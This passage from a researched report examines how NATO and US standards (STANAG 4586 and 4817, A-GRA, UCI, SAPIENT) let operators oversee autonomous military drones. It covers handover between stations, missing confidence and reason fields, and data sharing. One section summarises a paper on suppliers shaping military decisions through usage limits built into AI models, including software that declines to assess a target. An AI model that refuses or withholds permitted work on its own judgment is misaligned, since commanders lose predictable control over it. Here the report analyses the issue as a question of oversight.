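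None of the levels measures how well anyone understands the drone. An operator with every level of access to a drone that selects its own targets could see its position, fuel and camera angle without knowing why it chose one boat over another. The levels also don't determine who should use that access. According to the draft, compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because it does not cover operators' skills or the plan for operating together. The catalogue lists a separate agreement on minimum training for drone operators, STANAG 4670, which NATO updated in September 2025, but allies still have to agree on the plan.

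### What STANAG 4817 adds

STANAG 4586 covers only aircraft. If the frigate also had uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, it would need other standards for them, or a separate control station for each maker's product. STANAG 4817 is NATO's attempt to cover all of these vehicles with one standard. NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) gives its title as "Interoperable Command and Control (C2) of Multi-Domain Unmanned Platform Control Systems". The domains are air, land, the sea surface and underwater.

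The new agreement also covers more layers of command. Suppose NATO's maritime headquarters tells the frigate to search the strait overnight. The frigate's commander divides the area among the drones, boats and underwater vehicles, and their control stations send each vehicle a route. Reports return through the same layers. Under STANAG 4586, messages designed for drones are used only between the drone and its control station, and the layers above use a general-purpose family of NATO messages.

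STANAG 4817 is meant to give all these layers one reference architecture, a template that fixes a system's main parts and the interfaces between them. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025), the work began with the upper layers of command and later grew to include tasking individual vehicles and receiving their reports. Brett Steadman, who chairs the team responsible for the agreement, told Janes that it offers "standardised interfaces at multiple C2 layers".

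The agreement could help oversight by letting a commander follow a boat and an aircraft in the same terms, and by letting a headquarters receive reports with the meaning they had at the control station. This depends on a common data model, which is an agreed description of things such as vehicles, tasks and contacts and how they relate to each other. In a NATO presentation, Sawyer put convergence on such a model first in the agreement's roadmap for 2024. The roadmap also included new services such as chat and a reference implementation, which is working software that shows makers how to apply the standard. Chat is useful because asking the people who launched a drone is often the quickest way to find out why it did something odd.

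NATO's CMRE built a network for REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, two exercises held together. The network connected more than 200 vehicles and sensors from all domains and gave staff at the maritime headquarters a common picture of the whole exercise. It also supported control links to vehicles that complied with an unfinished version of STANAG 4817.

### The Baltic trial of 2025

NATO set up Task Force X Baltic in June 2025 as a pilot experiment in using uncrewed vessels to counter underwater threats. It was the first time Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for new concepts, tried its Task Force X idea at sea.

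The trial sent data from uncrewed surface vessels and other maritime systems to Mainsail, a tool that CMRE developed to protect undersea cables and pipelines. Mainsail combines data from many sources and uses AI to look for unusual behaviour near the cables and pipelines, such as a ship loitering above them. NATO's maritime headquarters received Mainsail for Baltic Sentry, a surveillance operation that began in January 2025 after a series of incidents involving undersea infrastructure.

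Janes reports that surface and underwater vehicles sent positions and contacts in STANAG 4817's common format. A contact is an object that a sensor has detected, such as a ship. The messages passed through a framework that NATO uses for CWIX, its annual interoperability exercise, and then into Mainsail. They contributed to a common operational picture, which NATO distributed to different operational centres.

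The trial was useful because it carried data from several kinds of vehicle to a tool that a real headquarters uses. But the reported results cover only data travelling upwards, and do not include an order sent down the same route, a vessel handed from one country's control station to another's, or an operator stopping a misbehaving vessel. They give no figures for delays or lost messages, and do not mention jamming. Task Force X Baltic was also separate from Baltic Sentry, so the trial did not test whether commanders could rely on the data during an actual operation. Even perfect data on where a vessel is and what it has detected would not show a commander what the vessel will do next.

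Combining data can also hide where it came from. STANAG 4586 defines fusion as blending information into a coherent picture, after which the origin of the individual items should "no longer be apparent". This keeps the map uncluttered but makes a suspicious contact harder to check, because two reports of the same ship may come from two sensors or from one sensor by two routes. In the F/A-18 shootdown, reports that agreed with one another made a false missile look real. It is unclear how far Mainsail lets its users trace a contact back to the vessel that reported it.

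*Parallel Progress, Divergent Systems*, a NATO Association of Canada commentary on the alliance's 2025 science report, calls Mainsail one of NATO's most mature examples of combining data from several domains, but an exception within the alliance. Different security classifications and companies' rights over their data still make it hard for allies to pool data or jointly audit systems, and NATO's data strategy acknowledges that national systems remain isolated.

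### Whether STANAG 4817 is in force

In October 2025, Janes described STANAG 4817 as in the final stages of development before possible ratification. Countries ratify an agreement individually, and NATO promulgates it afterwards. The August 2026 catalogue does not list STANAG 4817, so NATO had apparently not promulgated it by then, although some countries may have ratified it. There is no clear sign that this has changed since, so it is safest to treat the agreement as a draft.

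Development has been slow before. Müller, Segor and colleagues report in *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems* that it stopped altogether for a time while they were working on INTERACT, a European project. Meanwhile, the number of uncrewed systems keeps growing. The 2026 REPMUS exercise, which ended in Portugal on 25 September, involved 300 of them, along with 60 companies and representatives of 36 navies (NATO, 2026).

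A navy can write a draft standard into a contract, but the final text may differ. Two suppliers may also build to different versions of the draft, which would recreate the incompatibility the standard is meant to remove. Land forces seem to be further behind. Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* reports that NATO researchers are still trying to create standards for ground vehicles.

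The delays have made other approaches attractive. Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that NATO is looking at using AI to connect different command systems, and suggests that this could be quicker than waiting for standards committees. AI may well be good at converting between message formats, but it raises the same worry for oversight as a faulty vehicle-specific module. Without a standard, there is also no agreed meaning to test the translation against.

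### INTERACT's proposals for a shared control station

The European Commission funded INTERACT, and the European Defence Agency managed it. The participants, from eleven countries, were four lead research organisations and a wider group of companies and institutes. They wanted one standardised control station that could run several kinds of vehicle and pass control of them to other stations.

The researchers first had to choose a set of messages. They considered the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), an international standard that began as an American project for ground robots. They judged it workable but too focused on ground tasks, such as controlling robot arms. It also lacked some simple commands they wanted, such as pointing a camera at a given place. STANAG 4817 would have been the obvious candidate, but its results were preliminary and hard to obtain. *Interoperability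 Open Architecture of Unmanned Systems*, by Müller, Driessen and colleagues, also describes MAVLink in its survey of other systems. MAVLink is an open-source protocol that many small drones use, and the paper notes that it is vulnerable to network attacks.

The project chose STANAG 4586 for payload control because European forces already accept it widely, and proposed changes to make it fit other vehicles. The existing messages were designed for cameras, infrared sensors and imaging radar, so the project proposed adding sonar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also proposed new values for existing fields. For example, a message that sets a payload's operating mode would get extra options for vehicles working as a team. Extending an old standard is less elegant than designing a new one, but forces can use it sooner.

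INTERACT proposed a different standard, the Sensor Open Systems Architecture, for the link between a payload and the vehicle carrying it. The standard's first edition supported only sensors that use radio waves, such as radar, and left cameras for a later version.

The proposed station has two screens. One shows a map, mission progress and the status of each vehicle, and the other shows payload data. Each station controls at most four vehicles to avoid overloading the operator, even under stress. The frigate would therefore need two stations for its eight drones.

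The station displays nearly everything an overseer would ask for. For each vehicle, it shows position, speed, remaining power, health and current autonomy mode. It also shows planned routes, the tasks given to each team and their progress, and the state of the communications link. The common operational picture includes the age of its information.

One function on the list is named "provideMeaningfulHumanControl". According to its description, people should stay in control and be responsible for critical decisions. It is listed with display features such as gesture control and support for several languages. Most of the other functions name something that an engineer could build and a tester could check, such as a field or a button, but this one names an outcome. It doesn't specify which decisions are critical or what the person must know before making them. The word "appropriate" in defence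 policies has the same problem.

INTERACT's papers describe a design. When Müller and colleagues presented the overall architecture, they left for future work a demonstration in a simulated scenario and a roadmap for turning the proposals into standards.

### Handing a vehicle from one station to another

Coalition operations often require one force to take over another's vehicle during a mission. STANAG 4586 defines handover as passing control of a drone, its payload or its data link from one control station to another. INTERACT lists four pieces of information that the two stations must share during a handover: a request, an authorisation, the vehicle's owner and its controller.

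On the patrol, B's station ashore might launch a drone, fly it towards the strait and then hand control to the frigate. The frigate's station requests control, and B's operator authorises the request. The drone then follows commands from the frigate, and both stations update their displays to show the frigate as controller. B remains the owner throughout.

It is useful for a display to show the drone's owner and controller separately, because a single entry for "operator" would not distinguish them. If the drone is about to hit a helicopter, people need to know who can turn it now. The frigate's crew also needs to know that B has the right to ask for its drone back if B's headquarters wants to end the mission.

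A handover is risky because, for a few seconds, each operator may believe that the other has the drone, leaving nobody watching it, or both may believe that they have it and send conflicting orders. INTERACT's display shows the status of a handover next to each vehicle's alerts, which should help. A stricter design would have the drone report which station is controlling it, since the two stations' records can disagree if a message is lost, but the drone can be made to accept only one controller at a time.

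Control of the payload can be transferred separately from control of the aircraft. The frigate's crew could take over the drone's camera while B continues to fly the aircraft. This works well for surveillance. If the payload is a weapon, one country's operator could decide when to fire while another country's operator decides where the aircraft is, and each would need to see what the other was doing.

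A new controller also inherits settings that someone else chose. Under STANAG 4586, an operator decides before the flight what the drone should do if it loses its data link, for instance by setting a recovery route. Suppose B's operator set the drone to return to an airfield in B. If the link fails an hour after the handover, the drone will head for the coast. On the frigate's display, it could appear to be abandoning its search area for no reason.

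INTERACT's stations share their mission plans and progress with each other. In STANAG 4586, a mission plan includes the lost-link actions, so a station that received the complete plan would have them. INTERACT's outline does not specify whether the shared plans include these actions, and its handover entry does not mention the limits the previous commander set. In a careful procedure, the new operator would confirm the lost-link actions and the limits before accepting control.

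### What the messages carry and leave out

The table compares the three sets of standards and proposals against the data that oversight needs. The STANAG 4817 column covers only what Janes reported from the Baltic trial, so the agreement may contain more.

| Data | STANAG 4586 | STANAG 4817 in the Baltic trial | INTERACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode | Yes | Not reported | Yes, including autonomy mode |
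| Contacts | Sensor data, and positions of detected targets | Yes | Tracks and detections |
| Age of data | A shared clock, which lets a station calculate it | Not reported | Shown on the common picture |
| Intended action | Planned route | Not reported | Planned route and assigned tasks |
| Confidence in a classification | Main text does not call for it | Not reported | Not listed |
| Reasons for an action | Main text does not call for them | Not reported | Not listed |

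The standards cover the first four rows reasonably well. These are the things a pilot or ship's captain would want to know about any vehicle, crewed or uncrewed.

The standards only partly cover intended action. A planned route shows where a drone should go next, but not what it will do if it finds a boat on the way, or whether it has just changed the plan by itself. When an operator draws every waypoint, the plan on the screen normally matches the one in the drone. If the drone plans its own route, it has to send each new version back, and the display has to make the change obvious.

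A clearer omission is confidence in an object's identification. A line of text showing that the track matched a missile's flight profile and had not answered an IFF signal might have made the missile symbol look less certain to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Many tracking systems report how far off a position might be, but an operator can know where an object is to within ten metres and still not know whether it is a fishing boat.

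A standard that adds a confidence field would also have to specify how makers calculate the number and under what conditions they test it. Otherwise, one maker's "80 per cent" might mean that its software is right four times out of five in tests, while another's might be a raw score that nobody has compared with real results. Operators might then trust the number more than they should. Even with such a standard, the number could be wrong against an enemy who uses decoys.

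Reasons for a vehicle's behaviour are generally harder to standardise, but simple ones could help a lot. With the data on INTERACT's list, the frigate's commander could partly work out why B's drone left its search area. The health status should reveal a navigation fault, and a shared mission plan should show a new order, if B is willing to share it. But the operator has to find and combine this information while watching three other vehicles.

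A single field with a short list of causes would work better. The list might include a contact, a navigation fault, a lost link, low fuel and an order from the owner. INTERACT's proposal to add values to an existing payload message suggests that such a change need not be large. Makers could already send reasons through the vehicle-specific part of the display, but the frigate's operator would then have to learn three versions, and headquarters would probably see none.

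Such a field would show why a drone changed course, but not why its software classified a particular boat as a threat, because a short code cannot capture much of how a neural network reaches a classification. To assess the classification, the operator is often better off with the image itself and a second source.

The second source generally has to come through other standards. NATO's August 2026 catalogue lists STANAG 5527, on tracking friendly forces, and STANAG 5528, on forwarding information about them to "weapon delivery assets". A control station that showed this information next to a drone's own classifications would give its operator a way to catch a mistake like the one that destroyed the Tornado, as long as the friendly aircraft's position had reached the network.

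## How national forces connect autonomous systems from different makers

STANAG 4586 covers the link between a drone and its control station but leaves the drone's internal systems to the maker, including the software that decides where an autonomous drone flies and what it follows. If one firm supplies the aircraft and this software as a sealed package, the buyer needs that firm's help to change the software or examine the orders it gives the aircraft. The US Air Force is trying to separate the software from the aircraft, and Britain has done something similar with the sensors that detect drones.

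### Buying the autonomy software separately

The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines a standard interface between an aircraft and the software that runs its mission. For example, the mission software might command a turn towards a contact, and separate flight software, which keeps the aircraft safely in the air, would carry it out. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* explains that this split allows updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness.

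The main test case is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Five companies are competing to supply its mission software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, and the service will choose the software and the airframe separately. Software from two of the five, Collins and Shield AI, has in each case flown prototypes from both aircraft makers, General Atomics and Anduril. During one flight, Anduril's prototype switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own.

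That flight is good evidence that the interface works, but it raises a problem for oversight. After the switch, the aircraft looks the same on the operator's display, yet it may react differently to a lost link or an unexpected aircraft. An operator who is used to one program needs to know that another has taken over. The "feedback on system status" that Directive 3000.09 requires should therefore include the name and version of the active software.

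The same approach could make bad displays easier to fix. Colonel John Dayton, who works on the Air Force's mission systems architecture, said that replacing an operator interface used to take four months and now takes less than five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Dayton was describing laboratory work, and the figure presumably leaves out retraining the operators. Even so, if officials at the second senior review found a display confusing, the shorter replacement time would give them less reason to accept it.

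*Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government owns A-GRA and that the Air Force announced its public release on 28 July 2026. Ownership lets the Air Force give the specification to a rival supplier without asking permission. It should also make it possible to record what crosses the interface, including each order from the mission software and each reply from the aircraft, in a format the government can read. The recording would show, for example, that the software ordered a turn, but not why. Owning the interface does not give the government the source code, the training data or the supplier's test results, so it has to secure those in the contract.

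### A common set of messages

Open architectures for autonomy, platforms and weapons use the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) to standardise messages between systems. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*, it began as a standard for uncrewed aircraft and now also covers land, sea, space and cyberspace. The government owns this standard too. The U.S. Air Force released version 2.5 on 22 January 2026, and it is free to download from *open-arsenal/uci* (2026). It defines the messages for giving commands and reporting the situation, and the patterns in which systems exchange them.

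UCI does not prescribe how to encode a message or what kind of link should carry it, so two compliant systems may still need a converter between them. Programmes also adopt only the messages they need. A small camera drone has no use for messages about missiles, for example, but a programme could leave out status messages that an overseer would want. A contract that asks for "UCI compliance" should therefore list the messages it requires.

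The main argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of interfaces. If every pair of systems needs its own interface, ten systems need up to 45 interfaces and twenty need up to 190. With a common standard, twenty systems need twenty connections to it. But in a report from the research organisation RAND, *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study*, Dimarogonas, Léveillé and colleagues (2023) warn that a well-documented standard interface is not enough to guarantee interoperability. Engineers optimise an interface for a particular mission and build their assumptions about that mission into the design. For example, an interface for tracking ships might send a position every ten seconds, which would be too slow for shooting down a missile.

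Dimarogonas and colleagues also reviewed experiments with five interface standards that American weapons use, including UCI. They found that encoding and compression greatly affect how quickly systems process messages and how much link capacity they need. Even if two programmes use the same UCI messages, an operator in one could therefore see a drone's position noticeably later than an operator in the other.

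### The Army's profiles

The US Army narrows existing standards by writing interoperability profiles, which select parts of a standard and settle choices that the standard leaves open. The Army's profile for ground robots builds on JAUS, the standard that INTERACT's researchers found too focused on ground tasks. Its profiles for uncrewed aircraft take their control messages from STANAG 4586.

The aircraft profiles cover more of the connection than UCI does. The U.S. Army (2026) lists radio links, network protocols, control messages, and formats for images and other payload data. Newer profiles add autonomous behaviours, targeting metadata, and a handover process that allows one-to-many connections. If a buyer specifies a profile, there are fewer ways for a supplier's system to meet the specification and still be incompatible. But the Army has to revise the profile when radios change, while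 UCI can stay the same.

A government and industry working group, with more than 650 participants from over 100 organisations, maintains the aircraft profiles. The group also writes documents that define "private" messages, which carry data the common standard does not cover. These documents matter for oversight because a recorded fault code is of little use if only the maker knows what it means.

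The Army restricts access to its aircraft profiles more than the Air Force restricts access to its standards, giving them only to recipients who are eligible for export-controlled material. If the frigate's ally B wanted its supplier to build to UCI, the supplier could download the standard today, but it would have to show that it was eligible before it could build to the Army's aircraft profile.

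### SAPIENT and the British approach to sensors

SAPIENT is a British standard for connecting sensors, and the weapons or jammers they direct, to software that combines their reports. The Ministry of Defence paid for it and its research laboratory, Dstl, wrote it, according to BSI (2024), the British standards body that publishes it. Britain has used it as its standard for counter-drone systems since 2019. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) describes how it works:

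1. A sensor joins the network and declares what it can detect and how large its errors are likely to be.
2. The sensor analyses its own raw data and sends short reports of what it has found.
3. A "fusion node" combines reports from different sensors, filters out likely false alarms and gives more weight to zones that the user has marked as important.
4. If the fusion node finds a threat, it alerts the operator, often with a snapshot image.
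5. The fusion node can also give a sensor a task. For example, a camera told to "look at" a location interrupts its normal scan, checks the place and then resumes scanning.

People watching screens begin to miss things after 20 to 30 minutes, so SAPIENT was designed to spare them from watching raw video all night. In a trial, attackers simulated tampering with several sensors to create a blind spot along a fence, and the fusion node redirected cameras and radars to cover it. However, the account in sUAS News is promotional and gives no figures for missed intruders.

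SAPIENT's filtering can also hide evidence from the operator. If a sensor produces too many false alarms, the fusion node can lower its sensitivity. An empty screen might then mean either that nothing is there or that the sensor no longer reports faint targets. A display could address this by showing each sensor's current sensitivity and who or what last changed it. The network also carries mainly summaries rather than raw data, so investigators can examine the original recording only if the sensor's maker stored it and the contract lets the government have it.

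Sensor makers certify their own compliance, and Dstl provides free software that tests whether their messages follow the standard. The software can detect badly formed messages, but a well-formed message will pass even if the sensor has mistaken a bird for a drone.

In a NATO test in November 2021, SAPIENT enabled more than 70 connections between counter-drone and command systems, according to the UK government. NATO now plans to base a counter-drone standard on it, but reports differ on how binding the standard will be. sUAS News expects a full standardization agreement, while the UK government's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* describes a STANREC, which is a non-binding recommendation. The government's description is probably more reliable because its defence laboratory, Dstl, runs the committee that develops the standard.

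### The UK–US declaration

In March 2026 the United States and Britain announced a joint declaration of intent to set common data standards for counter-drone systems. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, led the work. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reports that the task force will require products in its online marketplace to comply. The Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, hoped to extend the effort to five more countries within weeks and to open the marketplace to as many as 25 by the summer.

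No clear public evidence links the common standard to SAPIENT. The American announcement does not name any standard, and Britain's guidance on SAPIENT does not mention the declaration. SAPIENT is an obvious candidate, because Britain already uses it and would have little reason to start again. But the two countries could instead agree on a translation between SAPIENT and an American standard, or write a new standard. Until they publish the details, a supplier cannot safely assume that SAPIENT compliance will give it access to the American marketplace.

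An American crew could judge how far to trust a British radar if the common standard includes the source and likely error of each detection. With only a position and a label, the crew would see a symbol much like the one that misled the Patriot battery in 2003.

### Why shared messages are not enough

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous systems need behavioural standards as well as message standards. Armed forces coordinate their people by training them in common procedures as well as by radio, so two pilots who have never met know who gives way. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) calls for similar rules for machines, for example on how they keep out of each other's way and line of fire.

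Its main illustration is set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different makers. These weapons can circle a target area before attacking. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other classifies it with high confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. The munitions can share these classifications with each other, but jamming prevents them from referring the conflict to a person, and their batteries are running low. A message format does not determine whether they should rely on the surveillance drone's identification, call off the attack or each follow their own logic.

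A less dramatic version of this could happen on the frigate's patrol, even with every link working. Suppose two of A's drones, P and Q, come from different makers and use the same valid messages to report contacts. Under P's programming, the nearest drone follows a contact while the others keep searching. Under Q's, the first drone to report the contact follows it.

At 02:00:00, drone P reports a boat four kilometres away. Five seconds later, drone Q reports the same boat from two kilometres away. P calculates that Q is nearer and goes back to searching. Q sees that P reported first and also goes back to searching. Neither drone is following the boat, although both understood every message correctly.

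| | P reported first | Q reported first |
|---|---|---|
| P is nearer | P follows | Both follow |
| Q is nearer | Neither follows | Q follows |

Testers could easily miss this. The nearer drone will usually see the boat first, so most trials would end with exactly one drone following it. A test of the messages would pass in all four cases. The frigate's display might even be reassuring, because two independent reports of a boat look like good coverage.

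Both makers could fix the problem by adopting the same rule, with a tie-breaker for drones at equal distances. They could also require a drone to claim a contact and wait for the other to acknowledge the claim before either changes course. UCI's exchange patterns could probably support this procedure, so message standards and behavioural standards are not entirely separate. The operator could also assign a drone by hand, but would first have to notice that neither drone was following the boat. A display field showing which drone has each contact would help the operator notice this.

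Behavioural standards have drawbacks. An enemy who learns a common rule can exploit it against every drone that follows it, and a rule that suits slow surveillance drones may be dangerous for fast jets. The Air Force also wants suppliers to compete on how their software behaves, which a detailed standard would discourage. It is probably best to start with the few decisions that drones have to make together, such as who follows a contact, who gives way, and what to do when their classifications conflict. When classifications conflict, a sensible default for armed drones would be to hold fire, though a force under attack might reasonably want a different one.

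CNAS also recommends that testers use shared simulation tools. This could be quicker than agreeing on standards, because the makers of P and Q would discover the gap in their rules once they ran enough patrols together in the same simulator.

### What suppliers control

Dennis D'Angelo, executive director of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, has said the service can no longer afford "closed, proprietary platforms". The Air Force's reasons are mostly speed, cost and competition, but closed interfaces also limit oversight. If only the maker's software can open a drone's logs, an investigator needs the maker's help to determine whether its product was at fault.

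US law requires a modular, open approach for major weapon programmes. In 2024 the Department of Defense told its buyers to commit to designated modular interfaces, open standards and certification that products conform to them. The government's rights to technical data and software depend largely on who paid for the development. It can generally share material it paid for with a rival firm, but if the supplier paid, the government can use the product and has much less freedom to pass on the details. These rules deal mainly with designs, manuals and code rather than flight logs and sensor recordings, so the buyer should ask for those explicitly, in a readable format.

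AI models give suppliers further kinds of control. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) begin with the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, over limits on how the military could use the company's models, but take no side on those limits. According to press reports they cite, the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk after disagreements that centred on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Wei and Shu are concerned that a supplier can shape military decisions without command authority, and they identify five ways this can happen.

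| How the supplier gains influence | Possible effect on the frigate's patrol (inference) |
|---|---|
| Usage limits built into the model or its terms | The software declines to assess a boat |
| Updates to the model | The same boat gets a different label after an update |
| The power to withdraw access | Assessments stop, or the navy accepts worse terms to keep them |
| Control over information about the model | Investigators cannot tell why a warning never appeared |
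| Users adapting to the model's habits | The crew stops looking for things the software never flags |

Withdrawal is mostly a danger with models the supplier hosts. A copy stored on the drone would normally keep working but stop getting updates. The last item is harder to prevent by contract, because it can happen without the supplier doing anything.

The proposed solution is to make models replaceable and keep the state in charge of everything around them. A model's output would first be converted into a common format. Software under state control would then check it against the state's rules and send it to a person, who could reject it. Only authorised people could turn a recommendation into an action, and the system would log the model, its version and what each person did. The state would therefore control which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version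 runs, what the model must refuse or refer upwards, what the logs contain, and who gives final approval.

Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and report no experiments. The hardest part may be replacing one model with another. A new model can fill in the same fields and still make different mistakes, so the navy would have to repeat its tests and retrain its crews. The state would probably also hire a contractor to build the controlling software and could end up depending on that contractor instead. The extra checks also take time, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

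State control and human oversight are different goals. A state that controls what a model refuses to do can loosen the limits as well as tighten them, and a supplier's refusal may sometimes stop a bad decision. But a commander responsible for an attack should at least know about such limits before the mission.

### The case for trade secrets

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A firm that spent its own money on a classifier could lose its advantage if the government passed the design to a competitor. Small firms with a single product have the most to lose and may choose not to sell to the military, which would leave it with fewer suppliers and worse software. Secrecy also has some military value, since an enemy who obtained the design could work out how to fool the classifier.

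SAPIENT offers a compromise by standardising what information components exchange but not how they work inside. According to UK government guidance, this protects suppliers' algorithms and designs. The government also accepts that buying a whole system from one supplier can be more convenient and can improve performance, assurance and technical support. Responsibility may also be clearer with a single supplier, because if an aircraft from one firm crashes while running another firm's software, each firm can blame the other.

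The case for secrecy is much weaker for information about how a product performs. A supplier can report how often its classifier mistakes fishing boats for attack craft without revealing how the classifier works. Fault codes, software versions and the image used for a classification reveal little more. The buyer could require all of this information and leave the source code with the supplier, perhaps giving official investigators the right to inspect the code after a serious accident.

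### Who sets the interfaces after the 2026 reorganisation

Until mid-2026, each American service largely chose its own interfaces, which is partly why the Air Force and the Army have such different approaches. A Department of War memo of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gives much of this power to a single office under the deputy secretary. The office will set and enforce joint technical standards, including UCI and Open Mission Systems (a related Air Force standard), for all the department's uncrewed systems. It can also stop any system from reaching the field, as far as the law allows.

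The office does not directly control the largest existing programmes. The services keep the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Navy's MQ-25 and MQ-4C drones and its medium uncrewed surface vessel, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). This leaves A-GRA's main test case, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, outside the office's direct authority. The office must still coordinate with these programmes on data architecture, communications standards and interface design, but the memo does not specify who decides if the office and a programme disagree about an interface.

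The Army's smaller drones do fall under the office, which raises the question of how its profiles should handle their STANAG 4586 messages. The Army could replace these with UCI messages or translate between the two. According to slides from a 2016 event of NDIA, an American defence industry association, engineers had already mapped UCI messages to a data model that included STANAG 4586 content. Translation therefore seems feasible, though it adds another step at which the meaning of a value can change. Replacing the messages would be simpler within the American forces but could make it harder to share drones with allies who use the NATO standard.

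The reorganisation also put the counter-drone task force behind the UK–US declaration under the new office. If the office applies UCI to counter-drone systems too, the task force will have to reconcile UCI with whatever it agrees with Britain.

A single authority could help oversight a great deal by requiring every small drone to report its active software, the age of its data and the reason for its last change of course, and by refusing to field drones that did not. But the office also has orders to move fast, and it decides when systems are ready for mass production. Meanwhile, independent checks have weakened. Scanlon reports that the Pentagon's testing office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, now watches only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The policy staff must also coordinate all policy on uncrewed systems with the new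 office, which presumably gives that office a say in the revision of Directive 3000.09.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for another organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. Congress must authorise the new command, and officials are due to discuss its proposed acquisition powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers already available, according to the memo.

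The command's mission includes working with industry to build and sustain uncrewed systems, which overlaps with the new office's job. It is not yet clear which of them would make the final decisions on interfaces. For now, the June memo gives that authority to the office, and a supplier designing a small drone should probably plan for UCI. If the command gains its own buying powers, its operators could specify which data they need on the screen better than an acquisition office could.

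## How armed forces describe, store and share the data

Message standards such as STANAG 4586 and UCI connect systems whose owners have already agreed to exchange data. They are less useful to people outside those agreements, such as a headquarters that needs a drone's contact reports for the first time and at short notice, or an investigator who needs them a year later. If the reports exist only inside the control station's software, each new user needs an export or a converter, or has to phone someone and ask for the information.

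NATO's *Data Centric Reference Architecture for the Alliance* (2025) calls this "application-centric exchange" and offers a template for replacing it. In a data-centric system, the owner publishes data in a standard form with a description attached, and any authorised person or program can use it without going through the application that produced it. The owner also treats the data as a product, so a particular team looks after it and answers to its users. This helps oversight because an officer who doubts a contact report can question the team responsible for the data.

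In this design, each country keeps and controls its own data stores, with no central NATO database, but follows common standards so that software can search across them. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Digital Transformation* (2025) describes the planned network, the Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, as a federation of "data lakes", large repositories for areas such as intelligence, logistics, and command and control. The command planned the first pilots for late 2025 and expected full development by 2028. One report from the patrol over the strait can show how the design should work, though probably not what happens on most ships today.

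### How a headquarters finds a drone's report

At 02:14:00, one of B's drones photographs a boat moving at 15 metres per second, or about 29 knots. The drone's software classifies the boat as a fast attack craft and sends a contact report to the frigate. Staff at NATO's maritime headquarters are looking for boats like this one but do not know the drone is there.

The frigate's control station first attaches metadata to the report. Under NATO's reference architecture, all data that users and applications post to shared spaces should carry metadata. The metadata follows the NATO Core Metadata Specification (STANAG 5636), which gives search tools a common set of attributes. Security labels follow STANAG 4774, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind a label to the data it describes.

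Software has to fill in most of these fields, because an operator watching four vehicles will not type them in. If the software records only the time the station published the report, and the drone took the photograph 18 seconds earlier, the photograph will look 18 seconds newer than it is.

The station then lists the report in a catalogue. The producer decides how easily others can discover it, so B might show every ally that it has contacts in the strait, or hide even the fact that it has them. NATO plans to join the catalogues of different countries and communities into a "catalogue of catalogues" that people and software can search.

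NATO describes two ways to search multiple catalogues. A crawler can visit each catalogue periodically and copy its entries into a local store, or a federated search can query all the catalogues live. Crawling is poorly suited to finding a fast boat, because if the crawler visits every ten minutes, the boat could travel nine kilometres before its entry appears. A live search avoids that delay but gets nothing from a catalogue that is offline, so the results should show which catalogues did not respond. Otherwise, a user who sees "no contacts found" can't tell whether the strait is empty or the link to B is broken.

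For moving objects, the headquarters would do better to find the drone's feed in the catalogue once and then receive each new report as it arrives. NATO's *DC-Data Centric Reference Architecture (Level 2)* includes stream processing among its services, so the design seems to allow this.

### Agreeing on what the words mean

An officer at the headquarters searches for "surface vessels", but B's software filed the boat under "fast attack craft". The search will find the report only if the software has a record that a fast attack craft is a kind of surface vessel. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that records such relationships so that software can use them. NATO's data strategy relies on a common ontology for defence and security, and NATO gives "unit", "target" and "weapon system" as examples of terms that an ontology might define.

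Existing ontologies overlap unevenly. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026) collected 63 public ontologies and ran a matching program on 1,653 pairs of them. The program found no matching terms in 1,006 pairs. Many of these gaps are harmless, since an ontology for smart homes has little reason to match one for military operations. But the program also found no matches in 39 of the 105 pairs of cybersecurity ontologies, which all cover the same subject. It may have missed some matches, and classified ontologies may overlap more or less than the public ones.

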